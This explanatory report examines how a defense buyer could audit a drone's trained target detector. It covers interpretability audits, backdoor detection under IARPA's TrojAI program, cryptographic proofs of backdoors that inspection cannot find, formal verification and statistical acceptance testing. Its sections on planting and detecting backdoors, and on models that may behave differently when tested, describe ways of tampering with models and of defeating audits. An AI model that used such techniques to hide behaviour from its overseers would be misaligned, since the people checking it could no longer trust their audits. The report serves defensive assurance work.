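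Audits using ordinary chat alone succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without examining the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. On the versions that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, and on most others they made little difference or lowered it. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of version.

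The investigator caused part of the problem. It sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to form a guess from good evidence. A stronger investigator might learn more with the same tools. Still, these were language models, which an auditor can question in plain English. An auditor could not use the tools that worked best on them to inspect a vehicle detector, because it only returns boxes.

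### Searching for tampering

A narrower task is to determine whether somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program on this called TrojAI in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's final results.

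For each round of the program, government testers produced a large set of models, some clean and some with backdoors. They released part of the set with labels so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on a closed server for scoring. The main measure became AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

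One family of detectors uses only the model's weights. These detectors learn which patterns in selected weights, or in statistics computed from the weights, are associated with tampering. The table gives the AUC of one fairly simple example, a linear classifier trained to distinguish clean weights from tampered ones.

| Round and task | Weight analysis | Best other result |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
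| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, control of a simulated agent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, control of a simulated agent | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are impressive for a method that never runs the model. For anyone buying a vehicle detector, the relevant rounds are 10 and 13, which both involved object detection. The same method was nearly perfect in round 10 but no better than guessing in round 13. Another team, whose own method scored only 0.51 on an object-detection round in February 2023, named the diversity of the triggers as one possible cause.

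Because of the symmetries described above, an attacker can reorder a network's units without changing what the network computes, so a detector must not depend on their order. On one set of small image classifiers, which had started from random weights, the linear method scored 0.54. When the team sorted each block of weights by size, which makes the original order irrelevant, the score rose to 0.87. Sorting lowered the score on some models that developers had adapted from a shared starting model. For one group it fell from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because those models still had their units in the same order and sorting removed that information.

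Even a detector with a high AUC can leave an auditor unsure whether a flagged model was tampered with. A detector with an AUC of about 0.96 might catch 90 percent of tampered models while wrongly flagging 10 percent of clean ones. If 10 of every 1,000 models that a military buys are tampered with, it would flag 9 of those and 99 clean ones, so 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. The tampering rate in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

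The teams also had labeled examples of clean and tampered models of the same kind, which a drone program would lack. Later rounds provided as few as one of each, and most teams adapted. But Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round and were very sensitive to training settings, such as the step size. Weight analysis also became less effective as models grew. A large network doing a simple job has plenty of spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor.

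For larger models, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. It searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The weights may guide the search, but the result is a demonstration that an auditor can repeat. False alarms remained a problem here too, because clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that act like triggers. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may label a picture of grass alone as a cow.

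Conventional inspection is better at finding backdoors in the layout of the network, the short piece of code that does the multiplying, than in the weights. Reese and colleagues consider layout backdoors fairly easy to discover, because most developers use well-known published layouts and a buyer can ask a supplier to justify any departure. They left such backdoors out of the program to concentrate on the weights.

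### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A better detector will not always solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and training data. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Anyone who holds the backdoor's secret key can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

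The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. For one kind of network, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new encryption standards on the difficulty of closely related problems. If the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no inspector can reliably tell the tampered networks from untampered ones, because anyone who could do so could also solve those problems.

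The theorem covers simple networks, either built on random features or with a single hidden layer, and the drone's detector is neither. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since proved a related result for a class of deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers cannot cryptographically protect a backdoor's trigger rule if they plant the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a common method in the research literature. If training could learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by the same procedure. However, the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the result concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from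 detecting that a backdoor exists.

The TrojAI results show that inspectors can find many ordinary backdoors, but the theorem means that a clean inspection does not prove a model has none. The theorem is not evidence that real suppliers are planting undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead, including where its random numbers came from, but they admit that this is much harder when the supplier provides expertise as well as computing power, which is the normal situation in a defense contract.

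### Proving properties over a whole region

Formal verification makes much better use of the weights, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret them individually. A program treats the network as a formula and computes what outputs it can produce.

The network 2 × relu(3x) is small enough to verify by hand. If x is between 0 and 2, then 3x is between 0 and 6, relu leaves it unchanged, and the output is between 0 and 12. This proves that the output never exceeds 12 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range, which no number of tests could do. The same reasoning gives the same bounds for 1 × relu(6x), so the symmetries that prevent a person from interpreting the weights don't matter here.

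Larger networks are harder because such bounds become loose. For example, in relu(3x) − relu(2x) over the same region, the first term lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4, so the simple method concludes that the output lies between −4 and 6. The output actually equals x and stays between 0 and 2. The simple method misses this because it treats the two terms as independent. To get exact answers, a verification tool can consider separately each combination of units being on (passing a positive number through) or off (returning zero). For each combination, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations, so a good tool has to rule out nearly all of them without examining each one.

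The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose advice tables engineers compressed into 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

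In 2017 researchers at Stanford tried a verification tool called Reluplex on these networks. One property they tested was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is nearly straight ahead and coming toward the drone. They wrote this as inequalities that put the other aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, with limits on the heading and speeds. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied. For some other properties it found counterexamples, which are encounters in which the network broke the rule. Engineers can replay such a case and fix the network.

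The Department of Defense's guidebook says the main use of formal methods on trained models is to demonstrate that hazardous combinations of outputs will not occur, which is possible if analysts can identify those combinations. It adds that where formal methods apply, they provide more confidence than testing can. As an example of scale, it cites Neurify, a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 units.

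Newer tools settle most of the standard ACAS Xu questions within minutes. In 2022 the organizers of an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights, and asked about changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. Network size is only a partial measure of difficulty, which also depends on the range of inputs being checked. If each pixel may change only a little, most units stay on or stay off throughout, and the tool has few cases to consider. If the range covers every possible picture, nearly every unit can switch, so there are many more cases.

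Most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and many models use low-precision numbers to save time and memory. According to the guidebook, the resulting errors can accumulate, so a property proved with exact numbers may fail by a small margin on the drone's own processor.

The other caution comes from a theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, which shows that a network that resists small changes to its input can have a tampered version in which every input is vulnerable, and that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. A sound verification tool would never certify the tampered version, so if it regularly certified the original, it would be telling them apart. Under the same cryptographic assumption, any efficient and sound tool must therefore usually fail to certify networks of this kind, even when they haven't been tampered with.

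### Why "contains a tank" is not such a property

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities. "Nearly straight ahead" translates into a range of angles that a tool can search. The detector's inputs are brightness values, perhaps a million of them. Nobody can write the inequalities that separate pictures with a tank from pictures without one, just as nobody could write low-level requirements for the detector.

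Engineers can still prove narrower properties. They might show that the detector never returns a box whose right edge lies to the left of its left edge, although a few lines of ordinary code after the network could guarantee that more easily. More usefully, they can prove that the detector still finds the tank in a test picture if every brightness value changes by up to one step in 256. This proof covers an astronomical number of pictures, but they all look the same to a person. Photographing the same tank after it has turned ten degrees produces far larger changes than the proof covers. Researchers have also written formulas for simple changes to the whole picture, such as brightening it evenly or rotating it slightly, and proved that some networks withstand them. They have no comparable formula for a net thrown over the turret or for a model of tank that the developers never photographed.

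The army's requirement is even harder to state as something to prove, because it allows the detector to miss one vehicle in ten. A proof covers every input in its region, so it suits rules that must never be broken. Even with a proof for the region around each of 4,000 test pictures, the army would not know how many of the next thousand tanks the detector would find.

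## How can an audit confirm a statistical performance requirement?

Nobody can prove from the detector's weights that it finds 90 percent of armored vehicles, so the functional audit has to rely on counting how many it finds in tests. Auditors already work mainly from test records, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. But a single failure no longer settles whether the requirement is met. An autopilot that takes three seconds to command a return instead of two has failed its requirement, while a detector that misses a tank may still meet a requirement that lets it miss one in ten. The auditors therefore need to know how many misses are too many for a given number of tries.

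For the drone's detector, the audit team would check that testers fixed the pass mark before the test and ran the same version throughout, and that the developers had never seen the test pictures. Then it would check the count and the arithmetic. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition, a software audit ends with a judgment on whether the software is fit for its intended use. Software can pass with some requirements unmet, as long as the shortfalls do not make it unsafe to use.

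### Wording the requirement

IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, says requirements should be attainable, testable and relevant to operations. A poor requirement for the drone might still sound testable, such as "The detector shall identify armored vehicles in daylight with 90 percent accuracy." Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so if only one picture in 20 shows an armored vehicle, a detector that never draws a box is correct on 95 percent of the pictures and passes. The Department of Defense's 2025 test guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack and is almost perfectly accurate.

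The army cares about recall, the share of the armored vehicles present that the detector finds. Recall can be misleading too, because a detector that draws boxes everywhere finds every tank. A second measure, precision, is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, but it depends on how many tanks are present. If the detector finds 90 of 100 tanks in one area and raises ten false alarms, its precision is 90 percent. If it finds nine of ten tanks in another area of the same size, with the same number of false alarms, its precision drops to 47 percent although the detector has not changed. A limit on false alarms per flight hour avoids this problem.

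The guidebook warns that the common metrics for combining recall and precision into one score weight the two equally, which commanders seldom do. It also advises against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they don't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether to compare peak or typical performance.

A better requirement for the drone could have these parts, with invented figures:

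| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of armored vehicles found. The detector finds a vehicle if it draws a box that overlaps it by at least half during the pass. False alarms shall not exceed two per flight hour. |
| Unit of count | One pass of the drone over one vehicle, however many video frames show it |
| Operational domain | Daylight, clear weather, 500 to 1,500 meters up, at least half of the vehicle unobstructed except by netting, in the mix of terrain and netting listed in an annex |
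| Threshold | At least 90 percent |
| Confidence | The contractor shall demonstrate the threshold with 90 percent confidence, in one attempt, on test data that the government holds. |
| Subgroups | At least 80 percent, also with 90 percent confidence, in each of 20 combinations of height band, open or wooded terrain, and netting or none |

The unit of count can greatly change the result. Suppose the detector has a 30 percent chance of finding a given tank in any one frame, and the frames are independent. Its detection rate is 30 percent if counted by frame, but 97 percent if counted by ten-frame pass, because it needs to find the tank only once per pass (1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97). Real frames are far from independent, so the actual gap would be smaller, but a contractor and an army that count differently could still get different, correct results from the same test.

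The mix in the domain matters as much. Suppose the detector finds 98 percent of vehicles in the open and 70 percent of those under nets. If a fifth of the test vehicles are under nets, its overall rate is 92.4 percent and it meets the threshold. If two fifths are, the rate is 86.8 percent and it fails. The army therefore has to settle the mix before anybody runs a test. (Whether the mix resembles a real war is a separate question.)

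### How many trials does 90 percent take?

A threshold is of little use without a confidence level. According to ASTM, a standards body, demonstrating a reliability figure always means demonstrating it with a stated confidence, commonly 90, 95 or 99 percent. For the drone, 90 percent confidence means that a detector whose true rate is 90 percent or lower has at most a 10 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 90 percent chance of being better than 90 percent, because that chance also depends on how many bad detectors contractors submit.

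The simplest test allows no misses. If the detector finds each vehicle with probability p, and the trials are independent, it finds all n vehicles with probability p^n. For p = 0.9, that probability is 0.109 after 21 trials and 0.098 after 22. So 22 trials without a miss are enough to demonstrate a detection probability of at least 90 percent with 90 percent confidence.

A test can also allow a few misses if it is longer. The probability of exactly k misses in n trials is

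C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are the misses. With 38 trials and p = 0.9, the probability of no misses is 0.9^38 = 0.018, and the probability of exactly one is 38 × 0.1 × 0.9^37 = 0.077. They add up to 0.095, just under the limit, whereas 37 trials would give 0.104. Allowing two misses takes 52 trials.

The table shows how often detectors of different quality would pass.

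| Trials | Misses allowed | True rate 85% | True rate 90% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 2.8% | 9.8% | 32% |
| 38 | 1 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 43% |
| 52 | 2 | 1.1% | 9.7% | 51% |
| 187 | 13 | under 0.1% | 9.8% | 91% |

All four plans give the army the same protection against a detector at exactly 90 percent. The chance of accepting a detector that falls short is the *buyer's risk*, or consumer's risk. The plans differ in the *developer's risk*, or producer's risk, which is the chance that a good detector fails (last column). A detector that misses half as many vehicles as the requirement permits fails the 22-trial plan about 68 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing that plan, a detector would need a true detection rate of about 99.5 percent.

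An army that picks the plan with the fewest trials therefore sets a much stricter standard than its own requirement, and may reject a detector that would have satisfied it. With 187 trials and up to 13 misses allowed, the risk of accepting a detector with a true detection rate of 90 percent and the risk of rejecting one with a true rate of 95 percent are both below 10 percent. No fixed plan with fewer trials achieves this.

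Reliability engineers have worked with this trade-off for decades. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of Britain's Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, explains that eliminating both risks would take an infinitely long test, so it uses two reliability values, a minimum the customer will accept and a higher value the producer designs for. The failure rate at the minimum is usually 1.5 to 3 times the rate at the design value. In the manual's example of an artillery fuze, the customer specifies only the minimum success rate and its own risk, and the producer chooses the design value and its own risk. A test of seven firings that rejects the fuze at the second failure leaves each side with a 32 percent risk. Cutting both risks to 10 percent takes 60 firings, with rejection at the 14th failure.

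*Reliability Test Planning*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists conventional test plans that all have a buyer's risk of 10 percent. A plan that allows one failure in 7,780 miles has a developer's risk of 58 percent, and a plan that allows five failures in 18,550 miles still has a developer's risk of 32 percent. DOT&E has no default limit for either risk and expects each program to justify its own, so an auditor should look for that justification in the test plan.

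Its other set of plans uses Bayesian methods to account for earlier evidence. With five failures allowed, this cuts the test from 18,550 miles to 8,580 and the developer's risk to 5 percent. The drone program could save flights in the same way, but only if it has earlier evidence worth using. Most of that evidence will come from the developers' own tests or from previous versions of the detector with different weights.

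### When failures must be rare

Suppose the army also requires that the detector mistake an ambulance for an armored vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sightings, and wants 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. If no failures are allowed, the number of trials, n, must satisfy 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so the test needs at least 2,995 trials. For rare failures, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

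The developer's risk is also high here. A detector that makes this mistake once in 2,000 sightings, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even at one mistake in 10,000, the chance is only 74 percent. The 2,995 sightings must also be independent, so photographs of a few ambulances from many angles would not suffice. For failures this rare, a safeguard outside the model, such as a person who checks each report, may serve the army better than a requirement it cannot practically test.

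### Second chances

All these figures assume one attempt. A detector with a true rate of 85 percent has a 2.8 percent chance of passing the 22-trial plan. If the contractor can try up to ten times with fresh vehicles and needs only one pass, that chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.028)^10, or about 25 percent. For a detector with a true rate of 90 percent, the chance rises from just under 10 percent to about 65 percent. The audit team may see only the last report, which accurately records that the detector found 22 of 22 vehicles.

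With conventional software, the rule that a contractor must find and fix the cause of a failure before retesting gives some protection against this. The rule does not work well for the detector, because the developers can retrain it with a new random seed, get different weights and call the result a correction without knowing why the old version missed a tank or whether the new one is any better.

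The contract can fix this by limiting the number of attempts and dividing the risk among them. If the army permits ten attempts and wants a total buyer's risk of 10 percent, it can allow 1 percent for each. Passing an attempt then requires 44 trials without a miss, and the 85 percent detector's chance of passing any of the ten attempts drops below 1 percent. The contractor should also have to report every attempt. If the detector and the test conditions stayed the same between attempts, auditors can add up the results. Over ten attempts of 22 trials each, the 85 percent detector would miss about 33 times, while a 90 percent detector would average 22 misses. Auditors should not combine tests held under different conditions, because the pooled average can mislead, as DOT&E warns.

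A test director can cause the same problem by extending a test that is going badly. For example, the original plan may require 22 trials with no misses. If the detector misses a vehicle, the director switches to a plan that allows one miss in 38 trials, and after a second miss, to one that allows two in 52. Each plan on its own has a buyer's risk just under 10 percent, but a detector that finds 90 percent of vehicles has a 17 percent chance of passing at one of the three stages.

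Testers can legitimately stop early or continue if they planned for it. In a sequential test, they compare the running count with an acceptance line and a rejection line after every trial, and the designer sets those lines to allow for the repeated looks at the data. According to the British manual, such tests are usually shorter than fixed-length ones, although they can be longer when the true rate lies between the two design points. They would save the drone program money on live flights but very little on stored pictures, since running the detector on another thousand pictures costs almost nothing.

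### When 4,000 trials are really 80

The binomial formula requires trials to be independent and to have the same probability of success. iTeh Standards' *Reliability testing* lists both assumptions for IEC 61123, the international standard for such test plans. Testers can meet the second assumption, even though some tanks are harder to find than others, by drawing vehicles at random from the agreed mix. Each draw then has the same chance of success before anyone knows which vehicle it is.

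Independence is the harder condition to meet. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 22 pictures of the same tank in less than a second. If the detector finds the tank in the first frame, it will probably find it in the other 21, so a contractor who counts frames could appear to demonstrate 90 percent with one easily detected tank. Counting each pass over a vehicle once removes that problem, but vehicles filmed on the same flight still share the same light and ground, and are often the same type of tank.

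The effect can reverse an audit finding. In the invented trace for detector 3.2, the detector found 93 percent of 4,000 armored vehicles. If those were independent trials, the army could be 90 percent confident that the true rate is at least 92.5 percent. Now suppose they came from 40 flights with 100 vehicles each. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such data are worth with the formula

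effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of vehicles per flight and r is the correlation between results on the same flight. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the detector always finds or misses all of a flight's vehicles together. If r is 0.2, the 4,000 vehicles are worth about 192 independent trials, and the lower limit falls to about 90.6 percent. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 79, the limit is 89.3 percent, and the detector has not demonstrated its requirement. The score is 93 percent in every case.

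Adding flights helps much more than adding vehicles per flight. If the same 4,000 vehicles came from 400 flights with ten each, they would be worth about 727 independent trials even with a correlation of 0.5, and the detector would pass with a lower limit of about 91.8 percent. Auditors should therefore ask for results by flight and estimate the correlation from them, which they cannot do if the test report gives only a total.

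### How a test set wears out

Developers can also make a test set unreliable by reusing it, even if they never train on it. Suppose they produce 20 versions of the detector, each with a true rate of 90 percent, and test them all on the same 500 vehicles. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will typically score about 92.5 percent. In a single test, that score would be high enough to demonstrate 90 percent with 90 percent confidence, yet that version is no better than the others. Real versions tend to miss the same vehicles, which reduces the effect. But if the developers can see which vehicles the detector missed, they can collect similar pictures and train on those, and the score may then rise much faster than the true rate.

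The Department of Defense guidebook describes a partial safeguard. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, and the program can divide this into one set for the developers and one or more independent sets for outside testers. The guidebook expects the test community to insist on being the accrediting authority for the independent sets, and it recommends that testers help divide the data. They should divide the drone's pictures by flight, because a random division would put frames of the same tank in both the training set and the test set.

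Even an independent test set becomes less reliable if the contractor gets a detailed score after every submission. The government can slow this down by returning only "pass" or "fail", logging each use and replacing the set after an agreed number of uses. An auditor can also compare the detector's score on the developers' test set with its score on an unused one. If it scores 96 percent on the old set and 89 percent on the new one, and both have the same mix of conditions, the developers have probably tuned it to the old set.

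### Twenty subgroups, twenty chances to be wrong

An army that worries about nets or high altitude might require a 90 percent detection rate in every subgroup. Running the 187-trial plan in each of 20 subgroups takes 3,740 trials. A detector with a true rate of 95 percent everywhere would pass any one subgroup 91 percent of the time but all 20 only 16 percent of the time (0.913^20), so the army would usually reject a detector that exceeds the requirement.

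The opposite mistake is to search the results for subgroups that support a claim. Suppose a detector has a true rate of 90 percent in all 20 subgroups. On average, it will "demonstrate" more than 90 percent in two of them by luck, and a contractor could advertise those two. An auditor who searches the same results for weak spots will also find about two subgroups that look worse than 90 percent. Neither finding means much until somebody repeats the test with new vehicles.

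The better wording in the table above deals with this by naming the subgroups in advance and giving them a lower threshold than the one for overall performance. With 63 trials in each subgroup and up to eight misses allowed, a subgroup with a true rate of 80 percent or less has at most a 9.4 percent chance of passing. A detector with a true rate of 95 percent in every subgroup has a 92 percent chance of passing all 20. The total is 1,260 trials, about a third of the number in the stricter plan. The army gives up some protection, because a subgroup at 85 percent will often pass. Where that would be unacceptable, the army should set a higher threshold for the subgroup and pay for the extra trials.

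### Why the wording decides who pays

As with any configuration item, the contractor must correct a shortfall against the specification under the existing contract, while the government normally pays to meet a need the specification left out. *MIL-HDBK-61A* adds that a functional audit does not focus on operational test results, although those tests sometimes reveal that an item has not met its specification after all.

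Suppose troops complain that the drone misses too many tanks under nets, and tests confirm that it detects only 70 percent of them. If the contract requires only 90 percent overall, and the detector achieves 92.4 percent on the agreed mix, the contractor has delivered what the army ordered, and the army will have to pay for new pictures and retraining. If the contract also requires 80 percent in each subgroup, the detector fails to meet the specification, and the contractor has to pay for that work.

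The Air Force's KC-46 refueling tanker, built by Boeing, shows how much can depend on the wording of a requirement. The parts at issue contain no trained model, but the contract question is the same. *KC-46 Tanker Modernization*, a 2019 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes two serious faults. The first was in the cameras and screens that operators use to guide the refueling boom. At certain sun angles, glare could wash out the picture of the aircraft being refueled. The contract required sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions, so Boeing agreed to redesign the system and refit every aircraft at no cost to the government.

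The second fault was that the boom was too stiff for light aircraft such as the A-10, whose pilots had to use extra power to stay in position. The development contract did not specify how much force it should take to compress the boom, and the Air Force had accepted the figures Boeing proposed. The Air Force therefore had to pay for the redesign and refit, at an estimated cost of more than $300 million.

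"All lighting conditions" is an absolute requirement, so a few washed-out screens were enough to show that Boeing had not met it. If the contract had asked for a clear picture in 95 percent of refuelings, the two sides would first have had to agree on which refuelings to count and how many bad ones were too many. A requirement for a trained detector will nearly always be statistical, so it will raise these same two questions, which an absolute requirement does not.

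In the plan with 52 trials, two or fewer misses demonstrate with 90 percent confidence that the detection rate is above 90 percent. Nine or more demonstrate with the same confidence that it is below 90 percent. Three to eight misses demonstrate neither, and a detector with a true rate of 95 percent falls in that range almost half the time. If the contract states that the contractor "shall demonstrate" the rate, the contractor has not yet done so and must pay for further tests. If it states only that the detector "shall find" 90 percent of vehicles, the contractor can reply that nobody has shown that it doesn't. A careful bidder will add the cost of that risk to the price, which is another reason for the army to choose a plan with a low developer's risk.

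A buyer can still negotiate away the strong position that good wording gives it. In April 2020 the Air Force and Boeing agreed that the government could bear the cost of changes to the vision system's new design after a preliminary review. Inside Defense quotes GAO's conclusion that the deal "effectively, reversed the original terms" that had held Boeing responsible. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) reports that the Air Force was planning to close that review and accept financial responsibility without first testing a prototype in realistic conditions. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* that by November 2026 Boeing had delivered 116 of the tankers to the Air Force and was still working on the vision system.

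## Does tested behavior predict behavior in the field?

Suppose the drone's detector passes the 187-trial plan. The army can then be 90 percent confident that it finds at least 90 percent of armored vehicles drawn from the same mix as the test. What the army wants to know is how many it will find in a war, and the test answers that only if four other things are true:

- The test conditions match the operational domain, which is the set of conditions the army has stated for the detector's use.
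- The domain stays the same after the test.
- Inputs close to the tested ones give similar outputs.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Tests of the autopilot depend on the same premises, but engineers can check most of them by reading its code. The code shows, for example, that the battery function compares the charge with 20 regardless of terrain or season. Nobody can check the premises for the detector by reading its weights, so each one needs separate evidence.

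### When the test conditions don't match

An Air Force experiment shows how badly a model can perform when its inputs change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program trained on one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile (also covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, December 2021). When the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer.

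The 90 percent in the headline is the program's confidence in its own answers, not its accuracy, and most of those answers were wrong. Defense One doesn't give the number of trials or a score for the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the poor performance. A 2026 article in Air Force Times describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with a second sensor.

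*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured it on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on images from two simple scenes, then tested it on new images from those scenes and on images from three cluttered ones. Shaya also trained and tested networks on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything else blacked out. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

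| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the training scenes, the network identified the right vehicle type three times out of four with the vehicle out of view, so the ground around each vehicle must have contained clues to its type. In new scenes, those clues made the network less accurate than it was without them. Other published networks score between 12.9 and 33.6 percent on the same change of scene, so the drop is not unique to Shaya's network. The task is harder than the drone's because the network has to choose among 40 types, but a detector can pick up clues from the ground in the same way.

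A contractor could have reported the 96.8 percent honestly, since the network had never trained on the test pictures, but those pictures came from the same places as the training pictures.

### What counts as independent test data

The Department of Defense addresses this problem in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on *training data* and adjust its settings with *validation data* from the same population. They share the *test data* with the testers, and these data may also come from that population. *Independent test data* contain no examples from the other three sets, and testers withhold them from the developers.

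Independent test data also have to represent operations. Testers must base the data on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defense planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The data must include both examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. The program manager must give testers access to the training data so they can tell which examples are unlike it.

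Under these rules, testers would fly the drone over ground that the developers never photographed, which would probably expose a detector that relied on the background. But a program could follow the rules to the letter and still learn little. "No common instance" doesn't exclude near-duplicates, such as two frames of the same tank taken a second apart. The Department of Defense also lets testers use synthetic data, even for the whole test set, and if the developers trained on pictures from the same simulator, the detector may have learned to rely on quirks of its images. Planning scenarios describe the war that planners expect, which may differ from the one that occurs.

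When a test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar examples, its overall score can mislead the functional audit. If a fifth of the independent pictures show snow and the contract covers only clear weather, the overall score doesn't measure performance against the contract's 90 percent requirement. Testers should report the two groups separately, using the clear-weather pictures to judge whether the software meets the contract and the snow pictures to warn the troops about using it in snow.

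### When the domain changes

A good match on the day of the test may not last. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. It separates several kinds of shift, which have different consequences for the drone:

- In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. Winter comes, or the army fits a new camera.
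- In a *label shift*, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. The enemy withdraws most of its tanks and leaves its trucks. The detector still finds the same share of tanks, but more of its reports are false alarms.
- In a *concept shift*, the meaning of a label changes. The army decides that a pickup with steel plates welded to it now counts as an armored vehicle.

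The army can calculate the effect of some changes in the field without running new tests. For example, a detector might find 98 percent of vehicles in the open and 70 percent of those under nets. If the enemy starts to put four fifths of its vehicles under nets, the overall detection rate drops to 75.6 percent. But if the enemy buys a different kind of net, the 70 percent figure is out of date, and only new trials can replace it.

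Enemies deliberately change how targets look. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". The same article repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's targeting system. Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are secondhand and describe an older version, but they show that an overall accuracy rate is a poor guide to performance in bad weather.

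### What monitoring can catch

Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, tells defense buyers to expect shift, probably more than once, during a system's life, and to plan to detect it and retrain the system. The manual also requires test organizations to enable "timely detection of data drift", record unexpected outcomes in the field, and support a return to an earlier version if the new one performs badly.

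Troops can detect a rise in false alarms by checking the drone's reports and finding, for example, that many of the reported tanks are tractors. These checks don't reveal the tanks that the detector missed. To estimate the misses, analysts have to search a random sample of the pictures in which the detector found nothing, which takes a lot of work. Suppose one picture in 20 shows an armored vehicle and the detector misses a tenth of these vehicles. A thousand pictures without a report will then contain about five missed vehicles, or about ten if the miss rate doubles. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

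Developers would therefore like to estimate performance without any checking. Some methods use the model's own outputs, such as its confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that a common type tends to overstate how well a detector is doing under distribution shift, which is when the estimate matters. In the Air Force's missile program, an extreme case, a monitor based on the model's confidence would have reported 90 percent. The radar paper proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data instead. This avoids relying on the detector's own guesses, but a real change in the number of targets could be mistaken for a fault.

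Other tools compare the incoming pictures with the training pictures and raise an alarm if they differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the accuracy and speed of three such tools for drones. Speed matters because an alarm on a search-and-rescue flight is of little use after the drone has landed. The alarm also shows only that the pictures have changed. New snow may ruin the detector or make tanks easier to see, and the army has to label some pictures to find out which.

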